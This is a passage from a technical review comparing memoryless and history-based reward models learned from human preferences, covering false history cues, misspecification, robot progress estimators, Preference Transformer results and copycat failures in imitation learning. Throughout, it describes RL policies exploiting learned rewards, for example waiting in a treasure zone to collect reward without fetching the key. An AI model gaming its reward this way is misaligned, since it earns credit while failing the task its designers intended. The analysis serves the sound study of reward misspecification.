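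A policy can also exploit a false cue more easily when it observes that cue. If it observes the false flag from the wall example, it can learn to go to the wall when the flag is off and return to the task when the flag is on. Without the flag, the policy may have no record of whether it has already touched the wall, and the later bonuses are harder to connect to that one touch during training.

But hiding the memory from the policy is an unreliable defence, because exploiting a false cue can take less information than doing the task. A policy can exploit "late and in the treasure zone" without a clock by walking straight to the treasure zone and waiting, since arriving early isn't penalised. Fetching the key first is harder without memory, because the right move from a given position may depend on whether the agent already has the key. Hiding the memory would then hinder the intended behaviour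 more than the exploit. A designer also can't hide history from a policy that keeps its own record, such as a recurrent network or a language-model agent that reads its own transcript.

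## What a memoryless reward model gets wrong when preferences depend on the past

The exploits described so far come from history that a reward model should have ignored, but in many tasks the past does determine how good a step is. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a care robot that should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. Handing over a pill is right if the last dose was eight hours ago and wrong if it was ten minutes ago, though the current state may look the same in both cases.

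A memoryless reward model has to give both moments the same score. More data or a larger network won't help, because no function of the current state and action matches what people want. Because of this misspecification, the proof that history can only lower the worst-case true return may not apply. It assumed that at least one memoryless function fits the labels, and there may be none when preferences depend on something the state doesn't show.

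*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys progress reward models for robots. Models that use a single observation are fast and easy to run while the robot is working, but they fail when similar-looking states mean different things depending on what happened earlier. The survey therefore treats progress as a hidden property of the task that depends on history, not as something a model can infer from an image alone.

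### How large the error has to be

Suppose two video frames look the same, but the task is 20% complete in one and 60% complete in the other. A model whose only input is the current frame gives both the same score, v. Its errors, |v − 20| and |v − 60|, add up to at least 40, so the average error is at least 20 points, half the gap between the true values.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ProgressCompass*, turn this into a general lower bound. For a scene o, the smallest average error that any single score can achieve is

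$$m(o) = \min_{v} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,|v - p_t| \;\big|\; o_t = o\,\big]$$

where p_t is the true progress at time t and o_t is the frame. If the frame settles the progress, m(o) is zero. One of their tasks is to press the same button eight times. If the frames just before each press look identical, their true progress values are 0, 12.5, 25 and so on up to 87.5. The best single score is then the midpoint, 43.75, and the average error on those frames is still 25 points.

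Averaging m(o) over the frames of a task gives an error floor for every model that reads only the instruction and the current frame. The researchers split this floor into three terms, one for each kind of missing information, and illustrate them with a single task. A robot has to take several red blocks to a green mat, working from left to right and returning each block to its starting place before picking up the next. When the robot carries a block back, the frame doesn't show which mat it came from. When the robot moves the middle block, the frame doesn't show whether the left one has already made its round trip. The frames just before and just after the robot puts a block down look almost the same.

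The theorem doesn't cover models that read the whole history, but it extends, with some probability, to models that read a few randomly sampled frames. If two runs of t frames differ only in a window of L frames, a sample of B frames misses the window with probability (1 − L/t)^B. For eight frames sampled from a 600-frame video with a ten-frame window, that probability is about 0.87, so a model that in principle has access to the history would still usually miss the only frames that distinguish the two runs.

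### Rewards that repeat

Some events should earn a reward only once, such as delivering a message. Suppose the event leaves the state unchanged, and people prefer a clip with one event to a clip with none but don't care whether it happens once or twice. A memoryless model that adds w for each event can't fit both judgments, because the preference requires w to be positive and the indifference requires 2w = w, which makes w zero. Repeated events will often be rare in short clips, so training will probably produce a positive w. A policy that repeats the event every four steps then earns 25w in a 100-step episode, although only the first event has any value.

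Thiébaux and colleagues describe a minimal version with two states, one where a goal is true and one where it is false. The agent should receive a reward only the first time the goal becomes true, but a memoryless reward function that rewards the goal state would do so at every step the agent stays there. They solve the problem by adding one bit to the state, which records whether the agent has already reached the goal. This doubles the number of states to four, only one of which carries a reward.

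A designer can sometimes prevent looping without any memory, by taking back the reward when the agent undoes the event. If opening a door earns 1 and closing it costs 1, opening and closing it over and over earns nothing. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ViStep-RL*, prove that this is the only kind of progress reward that closes every loop. Let F(φ, ψ) be the reward for moving from progress level φ to level ψ, and suppose that every sequence of moves that returns to its starting level adds up to zero. Define h(x) as F(0, x). Going from 0 to x and back shows that F(x, 0) = −h(x). Going from 0 to φ, then to ψ, then back to 0 shows that

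$$F(\varphi, \psi) = h(\psi) - h(\varphi)$$

so the reward has to be a difference between two levels. But this fix changes the task. A robot that should open a door, go through and close it behind itself would get nothing for the door, because closing it cancels the reward for opening it. If the event leaves no visible trace at all, as with a button press, there is nothing to take back.

Memory alone doesn't stop a reward model from rewarding the same progress repeatedly either. The agents in *ViStep-RL* gather evidence from images over many steps, and a program tracks which subgoals they have completed. Suppose a task has five equally weighted subgoals, the last of which is giving the answer, and an episode lasts 20 steps. If the reward at each step is the fraction completed so far, an agent that completes the first four subgoals in the first step and then stalls collects 0.8 × 20 = 16.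 An agent that completes one subgoal every four steps, answering at step 20, collects only 9. If the reward is instead the change in the fraction, the stalling agent gets a total of 0.8 and the one that answers gets 1.

Agents trained with rewards for changes completed 3.2 percentage points more of 500 test episodes than agents trained with rewards for the running total. The advantage was modest, and the reward came from a program that checked the evidence, not from people's preferences. Still, the comparison suggests that how a reward uses information about the past matters, as well as which information it includes.

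### One task worked through

Early and colleagues used the Key task to test reward models. A ten-step version of it shows how misspecification compares with a false history cue. The state shows only whether the agent is in the key zone, in the treasure zone or elsewhere. Each step in the treasure zone is worth 1 if the agent has already visited the key zone, and 0 otherwise. The agent chooses where to start, and walking between the two zones takes three steps.

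The table gives the true return of six trajectories and the returns that three reward models predict. The memoryless model gives a reward of 1 for each step in either zone. Of the two models that use history, one rewards treasure after the key and the other rewards treasure after step 5.

| Trajectory | Steps in key zone | Steps in treasure zone | True return | Memoryless | Treasure after key | Treasure after step 5 |
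|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Key, then treasure | 1–2 | 6–10 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 2. Early treasure, no key | none | 1–5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Key only | 1–2 | none | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Neither | none | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Late treasure, no key | none | 6–10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 6. Treasure throughout, no key | none | 1–10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose the designer has only trajectories 1 to 4, and people have compared trajectory 1 with each of the others and preferred it every time. The memoryless model predicts returns of 7, 5, 2 and 0, so it gets all three comparisons right. Its average loss is about 0.04, and larger weights would bring that arbitrarily close to zero, so the designer would see no sign of a problem in the model's accuracy or loss.

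A policy trained on this reward will nevertheless stay in the treasure zone for all ten steps, for a predicted return of 10 and a true return of 0. Any trajectory that visits both zones spends at least three steps walking, so it has a predicted return of at most 7. Changing the weights doesn't help. Leaving actions aside, a memoryless reward for this task consists of three numbers, one for each place, and a policy maximises their sum by staying in the place with the highest number, where it earns no true reward. The only exception is when all three numbers are equal, and then the reward gives the policy no guidance.

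This result depends on where the agent starts. If every episode began in the key zone, a memoryless reward with a large enough weight on treasure would produce the right behaviour by accident, because the agent would already have the key when it left. Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, report a similar result in a grid-world office where an agent has to pick up coffee and deliver it. A learner without memory did as well as learners with memory, but only because the shortest path to the office passed over the coffee tile. A misspecified reward can therefore be harmless when the environment forces the agent to meet the hidden condition.

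### What the labels can reveal

People could also compare trajectories 2, 3 and 4 with each other, and would find them equally good. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) recorded such ties as a label of 0.5 for each clip. Its reward model read only the current observation, so it was memoryless in the same sense as the one in the table.

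A memoryless model cannot fit both these ties and the preference for trajectory 1. If we ignore the order of the steps, trajectory 1 differs from trajectory 2 only in that the agent spends two steps in the key zone instead of elsewhere, and trajectory 3 differs from trajectory 4 in the same way. The model therefore has to give "1 beats 2" and "3 beats 4" the same probability, although people always prefer trajectory 1 to trajectory 2 and see no difference between trajectories 3 and 4. The same conflict arises over the treasure zone, between "1 beats 3" and "2 beats 4".

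With all six pairs labelled, a memoryless model does best by giving each of these four statements a probability of about 0.78, which leaves it with an average loss of 0.50. Both history-based models in the table have an average loss of 0.35, nearly all of it from the ties, where even a perfect model can't do better than a coin flip. More training won't close the gap of 0.15, so a designer who fits both kinds of model to the same labels can detect it. But real labels are noisier than these, and inconsistent labelling also raises the loss, so a designer who looks only at the memoryless model could easily mistake misspecification for careless labelling.

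The false history model passes this test. "Treasure after key" and "treasure after step 5" both predict returns of 5, 0, 0 and 0 for the first four trajectories, so they have the same loss on every comparison between these trajectories. Holding out some of the comparisons for testing wouldn't distinguish them either. But the false model predicts a return of 5 for an agent that stays in the treasure zone throughout, the same as for an agent that fetches the key first. As in the longer Key task, a policy will probably learn to skip the key.

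To tell the two history-based models apart, the designer needs a trajectory with a late visit to the treasure zone without the key, such as trajectory 5. People will prefer trajectory 1 to it, a preference to which the correct model assigns a probability of 0.99. The false model assigns it 0.5 because it predicts equal returns. An early visit with the key would be less useful. Suppose an agent is in the key zone at step 1 and in the treasure zone from step 5 to step 10, for a true return of 6. That trajectory would rule out "treasure after step 5", which predicts 5, but not "treasure with the key or after step 5", which predicts 6 and still rewards an agent for waiting.

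The memoryless model's error raises its training loss on comparisons among trajectories the designer already has, whereas the false history model's error appears only when somebody labels a new kind of trajectory. This is a real advantage of the memoryless model, but only if the designer collects the ties and checks the loss, and it doesn't make the resulting policy any better.

A policy in training may produce the missing trajectory itself. If it learns to wait in the treasure zone and people keep comparing its latest behaviour, they will soon see late visits without the key. Hyde and Santos built a method around this idea. They define a reward conflict as two moments with the same state, action and next state but different rewards. A memoryless reward function cannot produce both rewards. Their algorithm searches for the smallest set of hidden states that resolves every conflict seen so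 far, and an agent then trains with them. Whenever the agent encounters a new conflict, the algorithm adds that trajectory to its data and searches again.

On four tasks in the office grid world, performance varied widely during the first 20,000 episodes. Hyde and Santos attribute this to the algorithm picking out the wrong pattern in the history. These patterns led to such poor results that the agent's own behaviour quickly showed they were wrong, and the agent eventually performed optimally on all four tasks. On average, the algorithm needed to keep only 4 conflicting trajectories for the simplest task and 44 for the hardest.

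Their agent had an easier problem than a reward model trained on comparisons, because it saw the exact reward for every step. One contradictory reward was enough for it to reject a false pattern. With comparisons, a person has to compare the waiting agent with a better one, and the label doesn't show which step made the difference. If the designer collects all the labels before training the policy, nobody will correct the false pattern.

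Continued labelling doesn't fix the memoryless model in the same way. Once people mark down an agent for sitting in the treasure zone, training lowers the weight on treasure. The key zone may then have the highest weight, so the agent will sit there instead, until new labels lower that weight too. No setting of the weights leads the agent to fetch the key and then go to the treasure.

### Robot progress models with and without context

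In the worked example, the history-based models already track exactly the right information. *ProgressCompass* tested whether existing progress reward models can work out what to track. The researchers chose 24 robot manipulation tasks in which the current frame isn't enough to tell how far the robot has got, and took five episodes of each. They divided the 120 episodes by hand into 552 subtasks and recorded what information about the past a model would need in each one.

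They then ran five models twice on every episode, once with the instruction for the whole task and once with an instruction for the current subtask, which included the relevant fact about the past. The table shows the mean absolute error on a scale from 0 to 100. In the middle column of results, each subtask's scores start from its true position in the task. In the last column, they start from where the model's estimate for the previous subtask ended.

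| Model | Without context | With context, true starting point | With context, own starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgressLM | 17.95 | 4.18 | 16.70 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 15.59 | 3.43 | 4.66 |
| RoboMeter | 25.42 | 4.91 | 11.39 |
| TOPReward | 30.95 | 6.70 | 9.42 |
| VLAC | 24.43 | 4.50 | 17.13 |

Without context, the errors ranged from 15.6 to 31.0. With context and the true starting point, they fell by 77% to 82%, to between 3.4 and 6.7. The error was smaller in 93.3% of the paired subtasks. The rank correlation between predicted progress and time also rose to at least 0.90 for every model, up from a range of 0.53 to 0.74.

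Zhang and colleagues report large errors even in models that read or retrieve from the entire history. TOPReward could use up to 96 frames of an episode and still had the highest error of the five models. Another result was that one model's score had already reached 78% when a robot had inserted only one of three tubes. In the task with eight button presses, the scores for the different presses were nearly identical, as they would be for a model that saw only the current frame. A model with access to the past may therefore still fail to extract the fact it needs. This weakens the case for simply giving a reward model more history, but it doesn't favor a memoryless model, which can't extract that fact at all.

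The size of the improvement calls for caution because people supplied both the context and the boundaries between subtasks. An episode has 4.6 subtasks on average, so each covers about 22 points of the scale. If progress rises evenly within a subtask, a model that always predicted the midpoint of the correct subtask would have an average error of only about 5.4 points without using the video. Most of the drop in error from 25 points to 5 could therefore come from giving the model the current subtask, which is the part that is hard to infer from the history.

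The last column reports a stricter test, in which errors in one subtask carry over to the next. All five models still did better with context than without it, but the reductions ranged from 7% for ProgressLM to 70% for Robo-Dopamine and TOPReward. Even in this test, the models didn't have to detect when a subtask had ended.

The researchers also built a system, ProgressCompass, that supplies the context automatically. One vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, uses the current frame to describe the next step and how the scene should look once the robot has completed it. RoboMeter, with its weights unchanged, scores the frames since that step began. When the scores suggest that the step is complete, another vision-language model compares frames from before and after. A third, text-only component records the result and moves on to the next step only if the comparison confirms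 this.

This system reduced RoboMeter's average error from 25.4 to 9.3 without human annotation of the episodes, achieving 78% of the improvement that perfect context would bring. When the researchers withheld the description of the expected result from the model that checks the end of each step, the error rose to 17.5, and the number of episodes that stalled on an unconfirmed step rose from 7 to 40.

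All of these figures measure how accurately the models score recorded episodes. The researchers didn't train a policy on the scores, so the study shows that missing context makes progress estimates inaccurate, but not how much worse a robot would perform as a result. They also didn't test whether a policy could learn to exploit the components that supply the context.

### When the past affects labels for the wrong reasons

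People's judgements can also depend on history in ways the designer doesn't want to copy. Early and colleagues mention anchoring, in which an early impression influences later judgements, and the peak-end rule, the tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment and its ending. Suppose people give a robot that starts a task smoothly more credit for everything it does afterwards. A history-based model could fit this with a flag that switches on after a smooth start and raises every later score. The policy would then get more reward by making the first few seconds especially smooth, even if it did the rest of the task somewhat worse.

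A memoryless model can't represent such a flag. This limitation gives some protection here, but the model can still score the opening moves themselves too highly. The designer also can't find the problem by testing the history-based model on more labels from the same people. Those labels will contain the same bias, so a model that has learned it will look more accurate than one that hasn't.

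## Direct comparisons of memoryless and history-based reward models

Several groups have trained memoryless and history-based reward models on the same labels. The history-based models usually did better, sometimes by a wide margin. But the researchers wanted to know whether history helps a model recover the intended reward, not whether it gives a policy new cues to exploit, so their results are only indirect evidence about exploitation.

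### Five tasks that need memory

Early and colleagues tested their models on five tasks where the reward depends on the past, so a memoryless model could not succeed. Three were Timer, Key and the modified Lunar Lander. The other two were Moving, where the treasure zone slides from side to side, and Charger, where the treasure is worth more the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone. A program labelled each trajectory with its true return.

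The researchers compared a memoryless network with three LSTM designs:

- The final-memory model reads the whole trajectory and predicts the return from its last memory. The reward for a step is the change in predicted return when the model reads that step.
- The per-step model predicts a reward from its memory at every step and adds up these rewards.
- The skip-connection model also adds up per-step rewards, but its output layers receive the current step's features directly, so the memory only has to store the past.

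The table gives the mean squared error for returns, then the error for single-step rewards. Lunar Lander has its own scale, with returns divided by 100 and step errors in units of 10⁻⁵.

| Task | Memoryless | Final-memory | Per-step | Skip-connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | 130.8 / 0.217 | 3.15 / 101.8 | 7.31 / 0.263 | 0.61 / 0.073 |
| Moving | 22.2 / 0.068 | 13.0 / 3.03 | 11.1 / 0.069 | 5.31 / 0.026 |
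| Key | 7.76 / 0.011 | 0.36 / 0.010 | 0.49 / 0.002 | 0.39 / 0.001 |
| Charger | 7.78 / 0.025 | 0.69 / 0.037 | 0.63 / 0.005 | 0.13 / 0.001 |
| Lunar Lander | 2.30 / 7.48 | 0.42 / 120.2 | 1.22 / 9.34 | 0.50 / 7.37 |

Every recurrent model predicted returns better than the memoryless network on every task. In Timer, where returns run from −50 to 50, the memoryless network's typical error was about 11 points and the skip-connection model's was less than 1.

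The step-reward results are less favourable to history. On Timer, Moving and Lunar Lander, the per-step model was no better than the memoryless network, and the final-memory model was much worse. The final-memory model's average error on Timer was 101.8, whereas always predicting zero would give an error of at most 1 because the true rewards are all −1, 0 or 1. That average has a standard error of 60, so a few bad training runs may account for much of it.

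The final-memory model can fit returns and still get step rewards badly wrong because training doesn't constrain its predictions partway through a trajectory. If it predicts a return of 40 halfway through and 5 at the end, the second half receives a total reward of −35, whatever the agent did. The rewards for the whole trajectory still sum to 5, so comparing them with the return label doesn't reveal the error.

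Errors like this, which only move reward between steps, can still matter because training usually discounts later rewards. Early and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, which makes a reward 500 steps away worth less than 1% of an immediate one. In Lunar Lander, the final-memory model had the lowest return error of the four, but agents trained on it almost never earned the reward for hovering after take-off. Agents trained on the skip-connection model earned about 200 points from hovering. Both groups reliably earned the full reward for landing.

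The skip-connection model also produced the best policies overall. In Timer and Lunar Lander, its policies beat agents trained on the true reward, and in Lunar Lander they did so on every component of the reward. The researchers suggest that some of the model's errors may have made the task easier to learn. But they didn't train any policies on the memoryless network, so the study compares the two kinds of model only on prediction.

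They also tested the models on incorrect labels by swapping returns between trajectories. On the four navigation tasks, at least 30% of the labels had to be swapped before the skip-connection model did as badly as the memoryless network with correct labels, except on step-reward error in Timer. On these tasks, misspecification generally hurt performance more than fitting a fair amount of noise with a more flexible model.

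The training data made false history cues less likely than they would be in ordinary use. For the navigation tasks, the researchers generated trajectories from random actions and limited how many could have the same kind of outcome. Timer's 5,000 trajectories include at most ten with any one combination of early and late step counts in the treasure zone, so they cover many agents that arrived early, late or both. In Key, the limits result in 1,250 trajectories without the key, 1,250 with the key but no treasure afterwards, and 2,500 with treasure after the key. If an agent without the key wandered into the treasure zone late, its label of zero directly contradicts the false cue that being there late earns reward. The memory also held only two numbers, which left less room for irrelevant information about the past.

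Early and colleagues came close to testing for this false cue. They took the model with the most accurate step rewards from their ten skip-connection models for the Key task, and plotted its predicted reward against time, with and without the key. The model rewarded the treasure zone only after the agent had collected the key. However, because they chose this model for its accuracy, a false cue was less likely to appear in it than in the other nine.

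For Lunar Lander, the table covers only the best five of ten models of each kind. Many of the recurrent models got stuck at a return error of about 2.1, close to the memoryless network's, so they too had access to history but did not learn to use it.

### Preference Transformer and human labels

In Preference Transformer, Kim and colleagues replaced the LSTM with attention and the simulated returns with human comparisons. The model predicts the probability that a person prefers segment 1 as

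$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t w^1_t\,\hat{r}^1_t}{\exp \sum_t w^1_t\,\hat{r}^1_t + \exp \sum_t w^2_t\,\hat{r}^2_t}$$

Here r̂ₜ is the history-based score for step t, and wₜ is its weight. The weights in a segment add up to 1, so the average weight in a 100-step segment is 0.01.

The policy receives r̂ₜ as its reward, without the weight. For example, a step with a weight of 0.001 and a score of 5 adds only 0.005 to the sum that determines the preference, but gives the policy a reward of 5. The labels therefore constrain the scores of low-weight steps only weakly. Kim and colleagues found that the weights peaked at critical events, such as a robot turning towards its goal or flipping over, but didn't test whether policies exploited the steps in between.

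The researchers themselves labelled pairs of three-second clips. They compared Preference Transformer with a memoryless network and an LSTM based on Early and colleagues' skip-connection design, all trained on the same labels. They then trained policies offline, on a fixed set of recorded behaviour that the reward model had scored.

The tasks were to move a four-legged robot through a maze (AntMaze), make two simulated robots walk or hop, and have a robot arm lift a cube or put a can in a bin. The table gives average scores over eight runs, including runs trained on the benchmark's own reward. Arm scores are success rates in percent. For the other tasks, 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour.

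| Task and source of recorded behaviour | Human comparisons | Benchmark reward | Memoryless | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze medium, hand-picked goals | 100 | 73.9 | 31.1 | 62.9 | 70.1 |
| AntMaze medium, random goals | 100 | 68.1 | 19.4 | 20.1 | 65.3 |
| AntMaze large, hand-picked goals | 1,000 | 48.8 | 24.3 | 14.1 | 42.4 |
| AntMaze large, random goals | 1,000 | 44.4 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 19.6 |
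| Hopper, partly trained policy | 500 | 83.1 | 11.6 | 57.9 | 84.5 |
| Hopper, mixed with expert | 100 | 73.6 | 57.8 | 38.6 | 69.0 |
| Walker2d, partly trained policy | 500 | 73.1 | 72.1 | 77.0 | 71.3 |
| Walker2d, mixed with expert | 100 | 107.8 | 108.3 | 110.4 | 110.1 |
| Lift cube, one skilled operator | 100 | 96.8 | 84.8 | 91.5 | 91.8 |
| Lift cube, six operators | 500 | 86.8 | 91.0 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
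| Move can, one skilled operator | 100 | 74.5 | 68.0 | 62.0 | 69.7 |
| Move can, six operators | 500 | 56.3 | 47.5 | 30.5 | 50.5 |

Preference Transformer beat the memoryless model on ten of the twelve tasks, and its average score on the mazes was more than twice as high. The memoryless model did slightly better on one Walker2d dataset and on the cube-lifting task with data from six operators, but both differences are within the variation between runs.

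The LSTM also had access to history, but it beat the memoryless model on only six of the twelve tasks and lost on the rest. So access to history alone can't explain Preference Transformer's advantage. The attention mechanism, the weights and the training settings also differed, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

The clearest case of a task that needed history was teaching the Hopper robot a double backflip. The reward has to depend on how many times the robot has rotated, which its current pose doesn't show. An agent learned the double backflip using a Preference Transformer reward trained on 300 human comparisons, collected in three rounds as the policy trained. An agent with a memoryless reward failed to learn it.

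### Labels that don't depend on history

Kim and colleagues repeated the twelve experiments with labels from a program that always chose the clip with the higher total benchmark reward. That total is a sum of rewards for single states and actions, so a memoryless model can fit the labels. If access to history did much harm in this setting, Preference Transformer should have done worse than the memoryless model.

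On average, giving the reward model access to history didn't create more spurious cues to exploit. The history-based model scored 50.0 on the mazes, compared with 26.3 for the memoryless model. The two were nearly equal on walking and hopping (80.1 and 79.6) and on the robot arm (77.6 and 77.3). The researchers suggest that history helped the model learn a reward that was easier for the policy to follow, even though the labels didn't require history.

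Individual tasks varied more. On Hopper with expert data, Preference Transformer scored 39.1 and the memoryless model scored 80.0. The gap is about 2.6 standard errors, which is less striking because this was the worst of twelve results. A false history cue could cause a drop like this, but so could unstable training, and nobody examined what the reward model had learned.

The set-up also made some history cues hard to exploit. The model labels each step with its position in the clip, from 1 to 100, but not with its time in the episode. When it later scores the recorded behaviour, it uses only the latest 100 steps, so it has no record of earlier events. It therefore can't learn that a treasure is worth more late in an episode, unless the state or the recent steps reveal the time.

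In the main experiments, the policies and their value functions, which estimate future reward, had no memory. This would have made a false flag like the one in the wall example harder to exploit, because a memoryless value function gives a position the same value whether the flag is on or off. The fixed dataset also limits exploitation, because the policy can't try a new behaviour during training and see how the reward model scores it.

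In another test, the researchers gave the policy and value function the previous predicted reward as an extra input. Preference Transformer's average score fell from 49.4 to 37.8 on the mazes and from 83.7 to 76.9 on walking and hopping. Exploitation could explain these drops, but the researchers attribute them to the training algorithm, whose settings they had kept from the memoryless version. The policies' predicted returns would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports only benchmark scores.

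### Comparisons since 2024

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent study to compare the models on human labels. It used about 2,000 human comparisons per task, from 100 crowdworkers for locomotion and mazes and from 10 annotators for robot manipulation. Its baselines included a memoryless network and the transformer from *PrefMMT* (2024), which processes states and actions separately before combining them. *PrefMMT*'s own tests used only 100 human comparisons per task.

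On average, the transformer outscored the memoryless network in all three groups of tasks, by 77.4 to 60.7 on locomotion, 48.6 to 25.6 on mazes, and 73.4 to 62.7 on manipulation. Yuan and colleagues' own model, which combines four versions of the transformer's final stage, called experts, did better still on average. But the memoryless network had the highest score of all on closing a window, with 75.4% success to the transformer's 74.4%, which amounts to a tie over five runs. The researchers attribute this result to the task's fixed sequence of movements, on which the annotators almost always agreed.

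Part of the transformer's advantage on locomotion may come from how the models handle bad labels. A memoryless method that filters out suspicious labels averaged 67.3, closing about 40% of the gap between the plain memoryless network and the transformer. On one Walker2d dataset it beat the transformer, 72.8 to 70.4, although its results varied widely between runs. Filtering did not improve results on the manipulation tasks.

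When Yuan and colleagues flipped more of the locomotion labels, the transformer lost about 6.8 points for every additional 10% flipped, while the filtered memoryless method lost about 2.5. With 30% flipped, the memoryless method scored 59.8 and the transformer 57.0. The transformer's performance also fell most when the same number of comparisons came from more annotators, who disagreed more often. These results fit the worry that a more flexible model learns more of the errors in its labels. But the four-expert model has access to the same history and has more parameters, and it lost only about 3.4 points per 10% flipped. The way a model uses its flexibility therefore seems to matter at least as much as the amount of flexibility.

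*PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) provides a less direct comparison, between Preference Transformer and Inverse Preference Learning (IPL), which trains a policy from comparisons without a separate reward model. According to *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), IPL derives the reward from estimates of future reward that depend on the current state and action, so it has no access to history. With labels computed from the true reward, Preference Transformer averaged 91.7% success on four manipulation tasks, compared with 82.9% for IPL. IPL did better on two others, scoring 92.4% to 68.8% on lifting a cube and 50.8% to 35.6% on moving a can. IPL also differs from Preference Transformer in how it trains the policy, so these results don't isolate the effect of memory.

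They do show how much the same model's score can vary between studies. Kim and colleagues had reported 93.0% and 55.3% for Preference Transformer with computed labels on those two tasks, about 20 to 24 points higher than Liu and colleagues found. A difference of a few points between two kinds of reward model in a single study is therefore weak evidence that either is better.

Small choices in reward scaling may also matter. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* re-implemented both the memoryless baseline and Preference Transformer. It prevented negative rewards in Hopper and Walker2d, where episodes can end early, but left rewards unchanged in tasks without early endings. The sign of the reward affects how long episodes last, so if a comparison handled it differently for the two kinds of model, an effect of episode length could look like an effect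 of history.

### What the comparisons measured

An experiment testing whether a reward model's access to history creates exploitable cues would need to plant a false cue or measure whether the model had learned one. It would also need to train a policy on the learned reward and check the policy's true return. The table shows how far the main studies meet these conditions.

| Study | False history cue planted or measured | Policy trained on the learned reward | True return checked |
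|---|---|---|---|
| Early and colleagues | Not planted; memory inspected, mainly in the best models | Yes, but only for recurrent models | Yes, with the true reward |
| Kim and colleagues | No | Yes, almost always offline | By benchmark score, plus human comparisons on the mazes |
| Liu and colleagues | No | Yes, offline | By success rate |
| Yuan and colleagues | No | Yes, offline | By benchmark score or success rate |

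All four studies measured how well the trained policies performed, so a disastrous exploit would probably have shown up as a low score. A milder one could go unnoticed if the history-based model also captured what people wanted better. For example, if history adds 20 points by fixing misspecification and a false cue subtracts 5, the benchmark shows only a gain of 15.

The benchmark score is also an imperfect measure of true return when people provide the labels. Kim and colleagues found that their own choices often disagreed with the benchmark reward, partly because they marked down robots that had fallen over. A reward model could therefore match people's preferences better and still get a lower benchmark score.

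Experiments with planted or known distractors, such as those by Tien and colleagues, measure reliance on false cues more directly, but their reward models had no memory. A short literature search found no study that varies only the length of the history and also meets all three conditions, but the search was too limited to rule one out.

A researcher could run the experiment with an existing model by training Preference Transformer on the same comparisons with windows of 1, 10 and 100 steps, keeping the network and training settings fixed. In a version of Key, the comparisons could leave out late visits to the treasure without the key, so that waiting predicts the labels as well as fetching the key does. The policy would need to train in the environment itself and see the same history as the reward model. If longer windows raised the policy's predicted return but lowered its true return,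 the extra history would be the likely cause.

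## How extra inputs misled imitation policies and memoryless reward models

More direct evidence about misleading inputs comes from two related areas: policies that use several past frames to imitate an expert, and reward models that have no memory but receive inputs they don't need.

### Repeating the expert's last action

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict an expert's action from what the expert observed. A single camera frame doesn't show how fast the cars ahead are moving, so designers often give a driving policy earlier frames too. Yet several groups found that these policies did worse than ones that saw only the latest frame.

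In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) attribute many of these failures to what they call the copycat problem. Suppose a driver brakes at a red light for 100 steps and accelerates once it turns green. A policy that always repeats the driver's last action is right at every step except the one where the driver starts to accelerate. The policy can learn this rule even if it isn't given the past actions, because the movement between two frames reveals them. But when the policy drives the car, the last action is its own, so a car that starts out braking never moves.

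They argue that the problem arises when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the observation history reveals the past ones. Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) note in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* that the loss is low on validation data as well as training data, since new demonstrations contain the same regularity. The problem therefore isn't overfitting. Wen and colleagues treat it as a common form of causal confusion, which de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine had identified in 2019. In causal confusion, an imitator attributes the expert's actions to things that merely accompany them in the demonstrations.

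To test this, Wen and colleagues used six simulated robots and hid their velocities, so a single observation showed only joint positions. They trained policies on one observation or on two successive ones. A third version saw both observations but had to discard information about the last action unless it helped predict the next one. The table gives average reward over five runs.

| Robot | One observation | Two observations | Two, last action discarded | Expert |
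|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1300 | 1750 | 1970 | 2348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 683 | 1780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 696 | 4963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −57 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 929 | 2428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1260 | 1336 |

History helped on five of the six robots, although the gain on Hopper was well within the variation between runs. But discarding the last action raised the reward above that of the two-observation policies on all six, so those policies were losing reward by relying on it. On Hopper, discarding it made the error in predicting the expert's next action more than ten times as high but more than doubled the reward.

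The policies' behaviour also fits the explanation. The researchers trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. On every robot, its error was lower for the two-observation policies than for the experts, and on Hopper it was about eight times lower. Some HalfCheetah agents never started to move, even though history helped most on that robot.

### When copying gives the lower loss

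A follow-up paper gives a rough condition for when training will produce a copycat. In *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021), the expert's behaviour changes at a fraction ε of the time steps. If copying produces an error of 1 at those steps and 0 elsewhere, its average error is ε. Copying therefore has a lower loss than the policy that performs best in the environment whenever

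$$\text{error of the best-performing policy on the expert's data} > \varepsilon$$

If the expert changes its action once in 200 steps, ε is 0.005. A policy that watches the traffic light but misreads it in 1% of frames has an average error of 0.01, so copying fits the data better. The researchers say the argument isn't fully rigorous, because a third policy might both predict and drive well.

In the CARLA driving simulator, with the busiest traffic in its standard benchmark, a policy that saw only the current frame completed 42.7% of trips, compared with 33.0% for one that also saw six earlier frames. Each figure comes from three trained policies whose results varied by several percentage points, so the gap is only moderately strong evidence that the earlier frames hurt performance. The policy with history predicted the expert's action worse than the single-frame policy at moments when that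 action changed, and better at other moments.

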